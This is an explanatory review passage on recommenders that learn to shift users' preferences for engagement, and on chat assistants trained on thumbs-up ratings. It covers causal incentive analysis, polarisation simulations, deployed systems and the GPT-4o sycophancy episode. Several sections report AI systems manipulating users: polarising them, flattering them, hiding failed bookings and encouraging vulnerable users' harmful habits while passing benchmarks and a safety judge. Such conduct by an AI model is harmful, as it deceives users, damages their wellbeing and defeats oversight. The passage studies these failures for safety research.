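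Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. A car's collision warning is meant to change its own data, which it does whenever a driver brakes in time. A news feed is a problem because its designers meant it to predict the interests users already have but trained it only to predict accurately, which it can also do by changing the users.

Whether a given system will do this depends on more than the reward. Krueger and colleagues use three terms here:

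- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* when the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance.
- The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If the company judges its app by clicks per month, there is an incentive to show Ana topic B, whatever algorithm the company uses. The incentive is hidden from a myopic ranker, which learns only from the next click. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gives later clicks enough weight to reveal the incentive. Even that learner may not pursue it, because it may never try B often enough to find out that B leads to more clicks, or it may have easier ways to get them.

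Russell's example has a gap when put in these terms. He describes an algorithm that maximises the probability of a click on the items it presents, which is usually read as a myopic objective. Most practical recommenders were still myopic when his book came out, so the incentive was probably hidden from most of the systems it describes.

A seemingly harmless change to the training method can still reveal an incentive to change users' preferences. Krueger and colleagues examine *meta-learning*, in which an outer training process adjusts or selects the learners inside it. One such method trains many rankers side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each ranker may be trained only to get the next click, but one that happens to have made its users easier to please will score better at the end of the interval, so the outer process copies it. Krueger and colleagues'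 simulations, described in the next section, support this. Something similar could happen without meta-learning if engineers try several of these short-sighted rankers for a month each and keep the one with the most clicks.

### The path through the user

Researchers can check for such incentives before training a system by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of decisions, variables and rewards that shows which variables the system could control to raise its reward. Arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for everything else. A dashed arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it decides.

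Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a causal diagram for a media recommender. At each step $t$, it contains the state $S_t$, the action $A_t$ and the reward $R_t$ of the Markov decision process, plus a circle $\theta_t$ for the interests that the user's record doesn't capture. They include $\theta_t$ because two users with identical records can respond differently to the next article, as the students Alice and Bob did. This variable has two important arrows. One runs from $\theta_t$ to the next state $S_{t+1}$, because what a user cares about affects what she clicks. The other runs from the action $A_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, because what she reads can affect what she cares about.

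One can now follow the arrows from tonight's recommendation to a reward. In the first path,

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_1,$$

the app recommends a post, Ana clicks on it, and the click earns a reward. This is what the designers intended. In the second,

$$A_1 \rightarrow \theta_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_2,$$

the post changes Ana's interests, the changed interests affect which of the next recommendations she clicks on, and those clicks earn the reward. Her interests are now a means to it.

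Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to control a variable because it lies on a causal path from the system's action to its reward. Their formal test uses a hypothetical swap. Take the best available policy, and let one variable $X$ behave as it would have done under some other decision $d$, while everything else goes ahead as before. If $U$ is the total reward and $U_{X_d}$ the total after the swap, the system has an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

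$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

for some decision $d$.

The two-topic example passes this test over eight showings. The best policy is always to show B, which earns 3.5 clicks. If the app showed B eight times but Ana's interest in B stayed at 0.1, as it would have if she had seen only A, the total would fall to 0.8 clicks, so most of the reward comes from raising her interest in B. Over three showings, the best policy is always to show A. This earns 1.2 clicks however interested Ana is in B, so the app has no incentive to control that interest.

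The diagram has the same arrows in both cases, so one has to read it with caution. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that if no path runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, there can be no incentive to control that variable. If there is such a path, an incentive exists for some choice of the numbers, but not necessarily for all. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never show that one is present.

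Kasirzadeh and Evans build on this to define *user tampering*, which means changing a user's preferences or opinions as a means to higher long-term engagement, in two stages. Tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the hidden variables $\theta_t$. This requires a path through the variable and some achievable change in it that would raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In the two-topic example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the ideal learner exploits tampering because it opens with B, but would open with A if Ana's interest in B were stuck at 0.1.

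Read literally, the second definition is too broad. It includes the myopic system that found topic B by chance while exploring, because that system learns a different policy from the one it would have learned if Ana couldn't change. Yet planning to change her never increased its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that tampering must be learnable before it can be exploited, and this system seems to be an exception. The definition works best for learners that count later rewards.

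None of these definitions requires a plan or a model of Ana's mind. Q-learning raises the estimated value of showing B if many clicks tend to follow, without any concept of persuasion. The engineers don't need to want Ana to change either. They chose clicks as the reward and 0.9 as the discount factor, perhaps to stop the app from favouring clickbait. Albanie and colleagues already expected that such strategies could develop without the operator intending them.

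This literature uses the word "intention" in a technical sense. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines a system as intentionally influencing something if it has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it. The definition covers any kind of software, even a table of numbers. Engineers can therefore check for intention without settling whether software has aims, but the term doesn't imply blame as the everyday word does.

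### Why it is not reward tampering

Researchers who worry about AI systems interfering with how people score them usually have *reward tampering* in mind. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. But two squares set whether rocks and diamonds earn plus or minus one point, and the agent can change these settings by stepping on the squares. The agent gets the most points by changing the scoring rule so that both earn plus one, then delivering rocks as well as diamonds.

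Their paper counts Russell's social media case, if it is real, as an existing example of the same problem. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. A recommender's reward function is a fixed piece of code that gives each click a value of 1. When Ana changes, that value stays the same, but her probability of clicking changes. In the terms of a Markov decision process, Ana is part of the environment, so the system has altered the transitions (the odds of what happens after each recommendation) and left the reward function intact.

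This matters because several remedies for reward tampering protect only the reward function. One has the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. That would stop the agent on the grid from stepping on the squares to get a better score. It would make no difference in Ana's app, because the reward function there counts clicks now and will still count clicks later.

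A second remedy treats the true reward as a fixed fact the agent can learn about from the user but can't alter. But Ana's interests aren't fixed, since the diagram has an arrow to them from the app's actions. Under a third remedy, the agent uses the reward function the user would have given it if the agent had followed some harmless policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reject the second and third remedies, and one version of the first, for the same reason. The proofs that these remedies work assume that the hidden quantity, which on the grid is the intended scoring rule, gives no information about the next state. This is reasonable on the grid, because a diamond slides the same way whatever it is worth. In a feed, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which help determine the next state by affecting what she clicks. A designer could remove this dependence only by keeping all evidence of past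 success out of the system's records, and then the system could not learn which recommendations work.

They find another version of the first remedy more promising. It would replace actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. This version also has problems, which a later section discusses.

The disagreement over the label depends partly on what the system counts as reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues themselves say that nobody can identify tampering with a reward function without first deciding which part of the environment serves as the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans seem to have the stronger argument when the reward is clicks, but the case is less clear when it is a star rating, like the ones in YouTube's surveys. A user who gives a rating is acting as a judge, so a system that lowered her standards would come closer to rewriting the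 rule that scores it.

### How strong the incentive would have to be

Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that a causal influence diagram can't compare the strength of two incentives, so the path through Ana's interests looks the same whether it adds one click a year or a thousand. The sceptical blog post says that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but that the algorithms of 2021 probably weren't doing so. It argues that making people more predictable is hard and that any gain would disappear in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

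Noise is the weaker half of this objection, because a platform can average over many users. With Ana alone, noise would hide B's advantage, which is 0.3 clicks over eight showings, while chance typically moves the difference between the two totals by nearly 2. If clicks are independent and everyone is like Ana, about 160 people on each policy are enough to make the advantage twice its standard error, and a large platform could gather that much data in minutes.

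The other half is harder to answer. The weaker a feed's influence on people, the further ahead a system must look before changing their preferences raises the total reward, and the harder it is to train such a system. Topic B gains 0.1 with every showing, which is a very large effect. If it gained 0.01 instead, with the same start and ceiling, the two policies would tie after 61 showings, not seven, and the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.97, not 0.80. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the horizon needed would grow from about 5 requests to about 39. The effects measured in experiments on real feeds were mostly small, and Ie and colleagues warn that very long horizons cause problems for reinforcement learning. A learner would also have to find topic B among thousands of topics, most of which would never make up for the early losses.

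Preferences can drift even if the system has only a weak incentive to change them, or none at all, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Evidence that a feed has changed its users therefore can't show that the system was exploiting an incentive. To show that, researchers would have to train the same system again on people whose preferences its recommendations can't affect, and compare the two policies. No company has such users, but researchers can simulate them.

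## When a recommender learns to act on the incentive

In a simulation, researchers decide how much a recommendation changes a person, so they can check whether a learner takes advantage of that influence. Krueger and colleagues started with environments much simpler than a feed, which they called "unit tests" after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In each test, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by changing the data it will receive later. The environments are so simple that a learner that ignores the second way could probably have found it.

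### Two tests for short-sighted learners

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that keeps guessing just over 0.5 for the first number has an average squared error of about 1.25 on it, but from the next step on it can predict the other number perfectly. A learner that minimises only its current error should still guess zero for both, because the benefit always comes one step later.

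The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the reward for this round and takes 1 off the reward for the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is worth more when the discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set it to 0, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failing the test because the learner gives up reward now to be in a better position later, as the app does when it shows Ana topic B before she likes it.

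Ordinary training passed both tests. The second test used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely the more reward followed it. The researchers then added population-based training, the outer loop described earlier. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners still trained only on the immediate reward, but large populations now often failed, and shorter intervals made failure more common. A large population is more likely to include a learner that cooperates by chance, and frequent copying gives that behavior more chances to spread.

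Learners also failed when the interval was a single step, so an outer loop that looks further ahead than the learners inside it cannot fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second cause. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the last round too, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −1/2. The outer loop can therefore favour cooperators without looking ahead. With a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over each interval, failures appeared only when intervals were longer than one step. This supports the idea that there are two separate causes.

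The second cause can operate without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning records the average reward of each action. If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2. But the learner in this experiment repeated its preferred action 95 percent of the time, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned about 0. Whenever the estimate for defection rose above the estimate for cooperation, the learner would switch to defection, earn 1/2 once, and then lose 1/2 per round until the estimate for defection was lower again. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

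Those three runs make the problem look more common than it was. In the full set, 10 of 30 learners mostly cooperated, and the researchers had to arrange a favourable start, with a first round that followed cooperation and an invented memory of defection earning −1/2. So a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but without that start, the learner always ended up defecting.

A feed could contain a similar correlation. Suppose the app's records don't show how many topic B posts Ana has already seen. If most of the B posts in the log were shown to people who had already seen plenty of them, those people's clicks would make B look more attractive to newcomers than it is. A ranker trained only on the next click might then show B to new users and lose clicks at first, even though its training gave it no credit for later clicks.

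### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a user, with loyal types more likely to be picked. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the user will click on and puts one type of article at the top. The user type becomes more or less loyal depending on its interest in that top article. Its interest in that type of article also rises slightly each time, which is the researchers' version of the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before.

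The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. In one version, the learners trained separately. In the other, an outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With the outer loop, predictions improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole audience.

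A more accurate recommender might change its users faster simply because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two versions at equal accuracy. The outer loop caused less change than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. They take this to mean that a learner must be fairly strong before it can pick up the incentive. The result also required that the user types be about equally common at the start and that the rate of change be set higher for loyalty than for interests. They call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality".

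### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the simple learners in these tests don't represent the reinforcement learning that recommender researchers now use. In their own simulation, they use Q-learning to train a recommender to maximise clicks over 30 political posts, with a discount factor of 0.999. For each post, the recommender chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It has a record of how many posts from each source it has shown the user and how many she clicked on, but not of her actual click probabilities.

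There are five users. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other sources. A moderately left-wing user starts with 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist starts with 0.4 for centrist posts and 0.2 for the others. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, while the centrist's chances stay the same whatever she sees.

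Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each user. For a left-wing user, it spends roughly the first quarter of the sequence showing centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses indicate which kind of user it has. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing posts, which get few clicks but make the user keener on left-wing ones. It then shows left-wing posts for the rest. For a right-wing user, the pattern is the same with left and right swapped.

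Showing the right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. Suppose each one multiplies the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. With accurate information about her preferences, a recommender that showed her only left-wing posts would average 12 clicks from 30 posts. If it showed seven right-wing posts first, those would average only 0.7 clicks in total, but they would raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing post to its maximum of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then average about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

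Recommendations change the centrist less than any other user in this experiment, and the policy mostly follows his original preferences. This is good evidence that the policy shows left-wing and right-wing users opposing posts because of how those posts affect them. The same three phases appeared with new users who were not in the recommender's training, including one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.05 chance for every other type.

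The rewards are harder to interpret. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a recommender that picks sources at random and with a simple bandit-like baseline, which picks at random for the first ten posts and then always uses the source with the highest average reward so far. This baseline earned about as much as the trained policy. They find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a much less manipulative one did about as well.

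But the baseline polarises users too, as they acknowledge, because some of its random posts come from the opposing side. In the example above, about a third of its first ten posts would be right-wing, enough to raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to about 0.56 on average. So the comparison doesn't show how much of either reward came from changing the user. Training the same algorithm again with the polarisation switched off would show this.

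Both research teams wrote the preference change into their environments. In the news simulation, a topic always becomes more interesting to users when it appears at the top, and in the political one, opposing posts always harden the views of left-wing and right-wing users. The simulations can therefore show that a learner exploits such an effect, but not that the effect exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumed effect on experiments by Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. In the YouTube experiments described earlier, by contrast, a session of slanted suggestions barely changed people's attitudes.

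Their choice of algorithm also limits what the simulation can show. They used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the policy with the highest reward, because the neural-network versions that companies would use might settle on a harmless policy even when a polarising one gets more reward. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which policy gets the most reward than about which one a commercial system would find.

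### How far ahead deployed systems look

A deployed recommender could learn something similar only if its reward counts later engagement and its data show that changing users increases that engagement. Companies have published a fair amount about both conditions, but they choose what to publish. The internal documents that courts and regulators can demand would be better evidence of what a feed optimises.

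When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, it also made session length one of its main targets, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). A session can include several videos, so this target already covered more than the next click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning system that YouTube later used to generate candidate videos. The system credits each recommended video with the user's clicks and watching over the next 4 to 10 hours. In one live test, a new version of the method raised viewing time by 0.85 percent over the previous version.

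Ten hours can be a long horizon. In the weaker version of the two-topic example, where each showing of topic B raised Ana's chance of clicking by 0.01, B needed 61 showings to catch up with A. On an app with 20-second clips, Ana could watch 61 clips in about 20 minutes. A single clip may well raise her chance of clicking by much less than 0.01, but we can't judge whether a horizon is too short from the number of hours alone.

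How the system learns matters as much as its horizon. YouTube's system learned from a log of what earlier versions had shown people. Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving a logged recommendation more weight if the new version would make it more often than the earlier ones did. They apply this correction only to the recommendation being evaluated, because correcting for all the later ones would make the estimates too noisy. They therefore credit a video with the reward that followed while earlier versions were choosing the next videos.

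This makes it hard to learn a plan whose benefit depends on later steps. In Ana's original example, suppose the earlier versions showed her topic B once in forty requests. One extra showing of B loses 0.3 clicks immediately and raises her interest in B by 0.1, but those versions would rarely have shown her B again to gain from that interest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain is only about 0.02 clicks. A system that learns this way would keep showing her A, just as a myopic one would. Q-learning can do better because it estimates each choice's value as if the best available choices followed, although it still needs data on what happens after several showings of B.

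Ie and colleagues used a method with the same limitation in their live test on YouTube, which raised engagement. The method estimates each video's long-term value under the existing policy, then improves on that policy by one step. They point out that repeated training and deployment would continue the improvement, since each new model learns the value of the policy that generated its data. The limitation might therefore weaken over many versions, provided each one tries B a little more. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) corrects for several recommendations in a row, though its method also learns only from logged data.

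Neither YouTube paper shows that the gains came from changing what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about Chen and colleagues' system, which is built on the assumption that today's recommendation affects the user's state tomorrow. Chen and colleagues never isolate the benefit of that assumption, and the survey attributes the demonstrated gains to changes in which videos the system proposed and how it filled the page.

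Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company, has gone furthest towards optimizing over a long horizon. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a method that rewards short gaps between a user's sessions and counts them over a period with no fixed end. Kuaishou launched it fully in its app and reports that more users came back. This is close to the kind of objective that worried Russell, because anything that makes a person open the app sooner raises the reward, which could include a habit she would rather not have as well as better videos.

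Spotify has modelled habits explicitly. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes its work on recommendations for listening over months. One model predicts whether a user will briefly try an item, and another forecasts how strong a listening habit she will form with it. The habit is part of the design, and the designers regard it as a source of long-term satisfaction. The paper also says that recommenders in the industry still often optimise for short-term success. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, says that many methods prioritise clicks and saves over retention.

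### Why the name of the method says little

The newest systems are often *generative* recommenders. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains that these generate the next item from the user's history, much as a language model generates text. Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), they usually have the model generate a few candidates and reward the one that matches the next item in the user's log. The horizon of this training is therefore one item, rather than the long term. If Ana's log shows that she watched a sketch next, the model is rewarded for proposing that sketch, whatever she does afterwards.

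Netflix's recommender in *GenRec* (2026), by contrast, doesn't use full reinforcement learning, which the company considers harder to deploy and maintain. Instead, separate models score each logged engagement, with higher scores for those that encourage members to return, explore more of the catalogue or stay engaged over time. Training gives high-scoring examples more weight, so even a ranker that makes one choice at a time can favour a show because it tends to bring people back. If topic B's scores included the clicks it leads to later, such a ranker could favour B without any planning.

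Kuaishou's generative recommender, OneRec, uses reinforcement learning with a reward called P-Score. In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), adding this reward raised time spent in the main app by 0.26 percent. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls that time the most important metric in its tests. It also found that training on real users' feedback tended to increase time in the app, while training on a reward model's scores did more to increase interactions such as likes.

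*RecoMind* (2025) made the largest direct comparison of a myopic policy with a longer-term one, testing both with 40 million users of a video service. The myopic policy recommended the videos that users were most likely to save. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise rewards over a whole session. It raised the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 percent. These effects are large compared with the fractions of a percent that YouTube and Kuaishou report, so looking ahead can greatly increase viewing in a real system. We can't tell from these results how the policy did it. It may have been better at finding what people already liked, or at ordering videos so that users didn't tire of them.

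### Product tests as an outer loop

Companies also select models by A/B testing, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and keep the version that does best. As the previous section suggested, A/B testing could act as an outer loop if a company judges myopic rankers by their results over a month or more. The claim that A/B tests can reveal a hidden incentive this way is inferred from how they work, not from an experiment.

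In Ana's example, the length of the test could change which ranker wins. Suppose two myopic rankers differ in a technical detail that happens to make one show more of topic B. The ranker that favours A would win a test that ended after three showings, but the one that favours B would win a test that ended after eight. Engineers who picked the ranker that favours B would see only that users clicked more.

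Large platforms can detect tiny effects of this kind. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test in which Kuaishou gave 20 percent of its users a new model from November to December 2024. Weekly retention rose by 0.021 percent, and the paper calls even a gain of 0.02 percent highly significant at this scale. Selection can also continue over many rounds. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube tests, each successful version became the baseline for the next.

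Still, an A/B test is a weak outer loop compared with those in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. They found most failures in large populations with frequent copying, whereas a company usually compares a few versions over days or months. Its engineers also design most of the differences between versions, so there are fewer accidental strategies to select from. Chen and colleagues note that because only a small share of users saw their test version, nearly all of its training data came from users of the existing system. The test version therefore learned little from any changes it made to its own users, but those changes still counted in its results.

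### The evidence from live systems

No published study appears to have measured a live recommender learning to change its users' preferences because doing so increased its reward. The closest evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and adjusted their feeds. As a result, the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

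This shows that a real recommender can make a temporary change in behaviour last. But the campaign started the change, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender giving up engagement now to gain more later. It also doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed. The paper suggests that a well-designed campaign can help a platform discover preferences users already had. In that case, the feeds would have improved because the system predicted those preferences more accurately.

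A company could get much closer to an answer by ending a test like the one in *RecoMind* with the comparison suggested earlier, in which both groups choose from the same slates. If their choices differed, the company could look up which recommendations were responsible and whether they had reduced engagement when first made. If they had, but the longer-term policy kept making them and the myopic policy did not, that would be the pattern Kasirzadeh and Evans found in their simulated users.

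## Language-model assistants trained on user feedback

Assistants such as ChatGPT influence the same people who rate them. Suppose Ana skipped her sister's birthday dinner for a concert, and her sister has stopped answering her messages. Ana asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong, then rates its reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the company trains on these ratings, it can end up rewarding a reply for helping Ana or for telling her what she wants to hear.

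Companies build an assistant from a language model, a system that learns from many examples to generate text. They first train the model to imitate good replies. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores have usually come from paid annotators, but users' own ratings are attractive because they are free, keep arriving and reflect what customers like.

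A feed can only choose among existing items, but an assistant writes a new reply to each request. It can therefore fit its argument to what Ana has just said about herself, and unlike the app, which ran out of pottery videos, it never runs out of material.

The feedback also comes at a different time. Ana clicks on a post before she has read it, but she rates a reply afterwards, when it may already have changed her mind about the dinner. An assistant can therefore be rewarded for influencing her even when training covers only single replies, as much of it does. In the two-topic example, changing Ana's taste increased the reward only after several more showings, so a myopic system gained nothing from planning it.

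### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model on these conversations using KTO, a method that needs only good and bad examples, not pairs of replies to the same prompt. They repeated the process with the updated model and new users until the ratings stopped rising.

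The conversations started from about 128,000 situations written by another language model. These situations covered 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations, in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to go on drinking, gambling, stealing or the like, and hopes for approval | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had failed |
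| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political-questions | Asks about a disputed topic in a way that gives away an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model had behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some of the action-advice ones. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and gave her tips on not getting caught. Gemma-2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

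Some of this behaviour doesn't change what people want. The gambler wanted approval before the conversation began, and the traveller can't see that the booking failed. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values.

Action-advice most closely matches the path through the user shown in causal influence diagrams. The model's first reply makes the user more likely to try the harmful action. Simulated users who try it have a good experience, which can raise their rating of the next reply. The reward therefore depends on changing what the user does, and a horizon of two replies is long enough for the model to learn this in training.

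### Singling out vulnerable users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This is implausible, because many people seeking help would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model also received notes on each user's background, which described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

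Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why such a small share is enough, suppose an encouraging reply gets a rating of 9 from a vulnerable user and 2 from anyone else, while an honest reply gets a 4 and an 8. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement has the higher average only when more than about 55 percent of users are vulnerable. If it can, encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average rating however few of them there are. At 2 percent, the average rises from 7.92 with honest replies for everyone to 8.02. An engineer would see a slight improvement and good behaviour towards 98 percent of users.

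Removing words like "gullible" from the notes would not solve the problem. In another test, half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use the colour, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, both groups started with identical information, so the model could identify vulnerable users only from the conversation. It made more mistakes, but 75 percent of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent for the others.

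Standard tests could easily miss a model like this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Even the models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference from before.

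### Safety data and a judge

A company would probably not train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Williams and colleagues first mixed in existing safety data, which contain examples of harmless and harmful replies. Even when the safety data made up 75 percent of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk. But they improved the model's benchmark scores, so it looked safer while still giving vulnerable users harmful encouragement.

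The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training, even if users had liked them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

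In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to talk users out of the booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge let many such replies through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Users will eventually discover that a booking they were told had succeeded doesn't exist, but they may never realise that the model talked them out of a trip.

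The filter failed differently in therapy-talk. The judge flagged most of the bad conversations, and those that remained were much milder, but training on them still made the model consistently harmful. A filter can therefore fail even when it removes the worst examples, because the model also learns what users reward from the borderline ones that pass.

### Would real users rate replies like this?

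Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are artificial. The booking tool fails every time, and trying something harmful reliably turns out well. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would. Real users may reward bad replies because they like agreement, can't see what the assistant did, or rate a reply before its consequences arrive. If 2 percent of users are enough to cause the problem, it can arise even when most people rate sensibly.

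This reply is convincing for the booking setting, where even users who aren't unusually gullible may thank an assistant for a ticket that doesn't exist. It is less convincing for therapy-talk. The simulated vulnerable users may be few, but they reliably reward encouragement, and the researchers had a rating for every reply. Real users rate replies only occasionally, and someone who welcomes encouragement one day may resent it a few days later. In three of the four settings, the same model served as the simulated rater and the starting point for training, so training may have found some weaknesses that people don't share.

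Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, partly because it would be unethical to encourage people to gamble or take drugs. They instead cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback could teach models to convince real annotators that wrong answers were right. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score it. But giving a wrong answer to a factual question is very different from telling someone to keep drinking, so the evidence for the therapy result still comes from simulated users.

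### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

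OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse.

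User ratings also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users' results were favourable. Selection by this kind of A/B test could also reward a recommender for changing its users. Because users' approval helped both to train the model and to get it released, the same bias affected both stages.

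In this episode, a large developer used ratings from ordinary users as a reward and now considers them a likely contributor to the problem. A trial with users gave favourable results despite the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that trained the same model with and without the new signal, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of training its models, so it is also unclear how much the update increased their influence. Neither account measures whether anyone's views or habits changed during those few days.

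### What assistants do to their users' views

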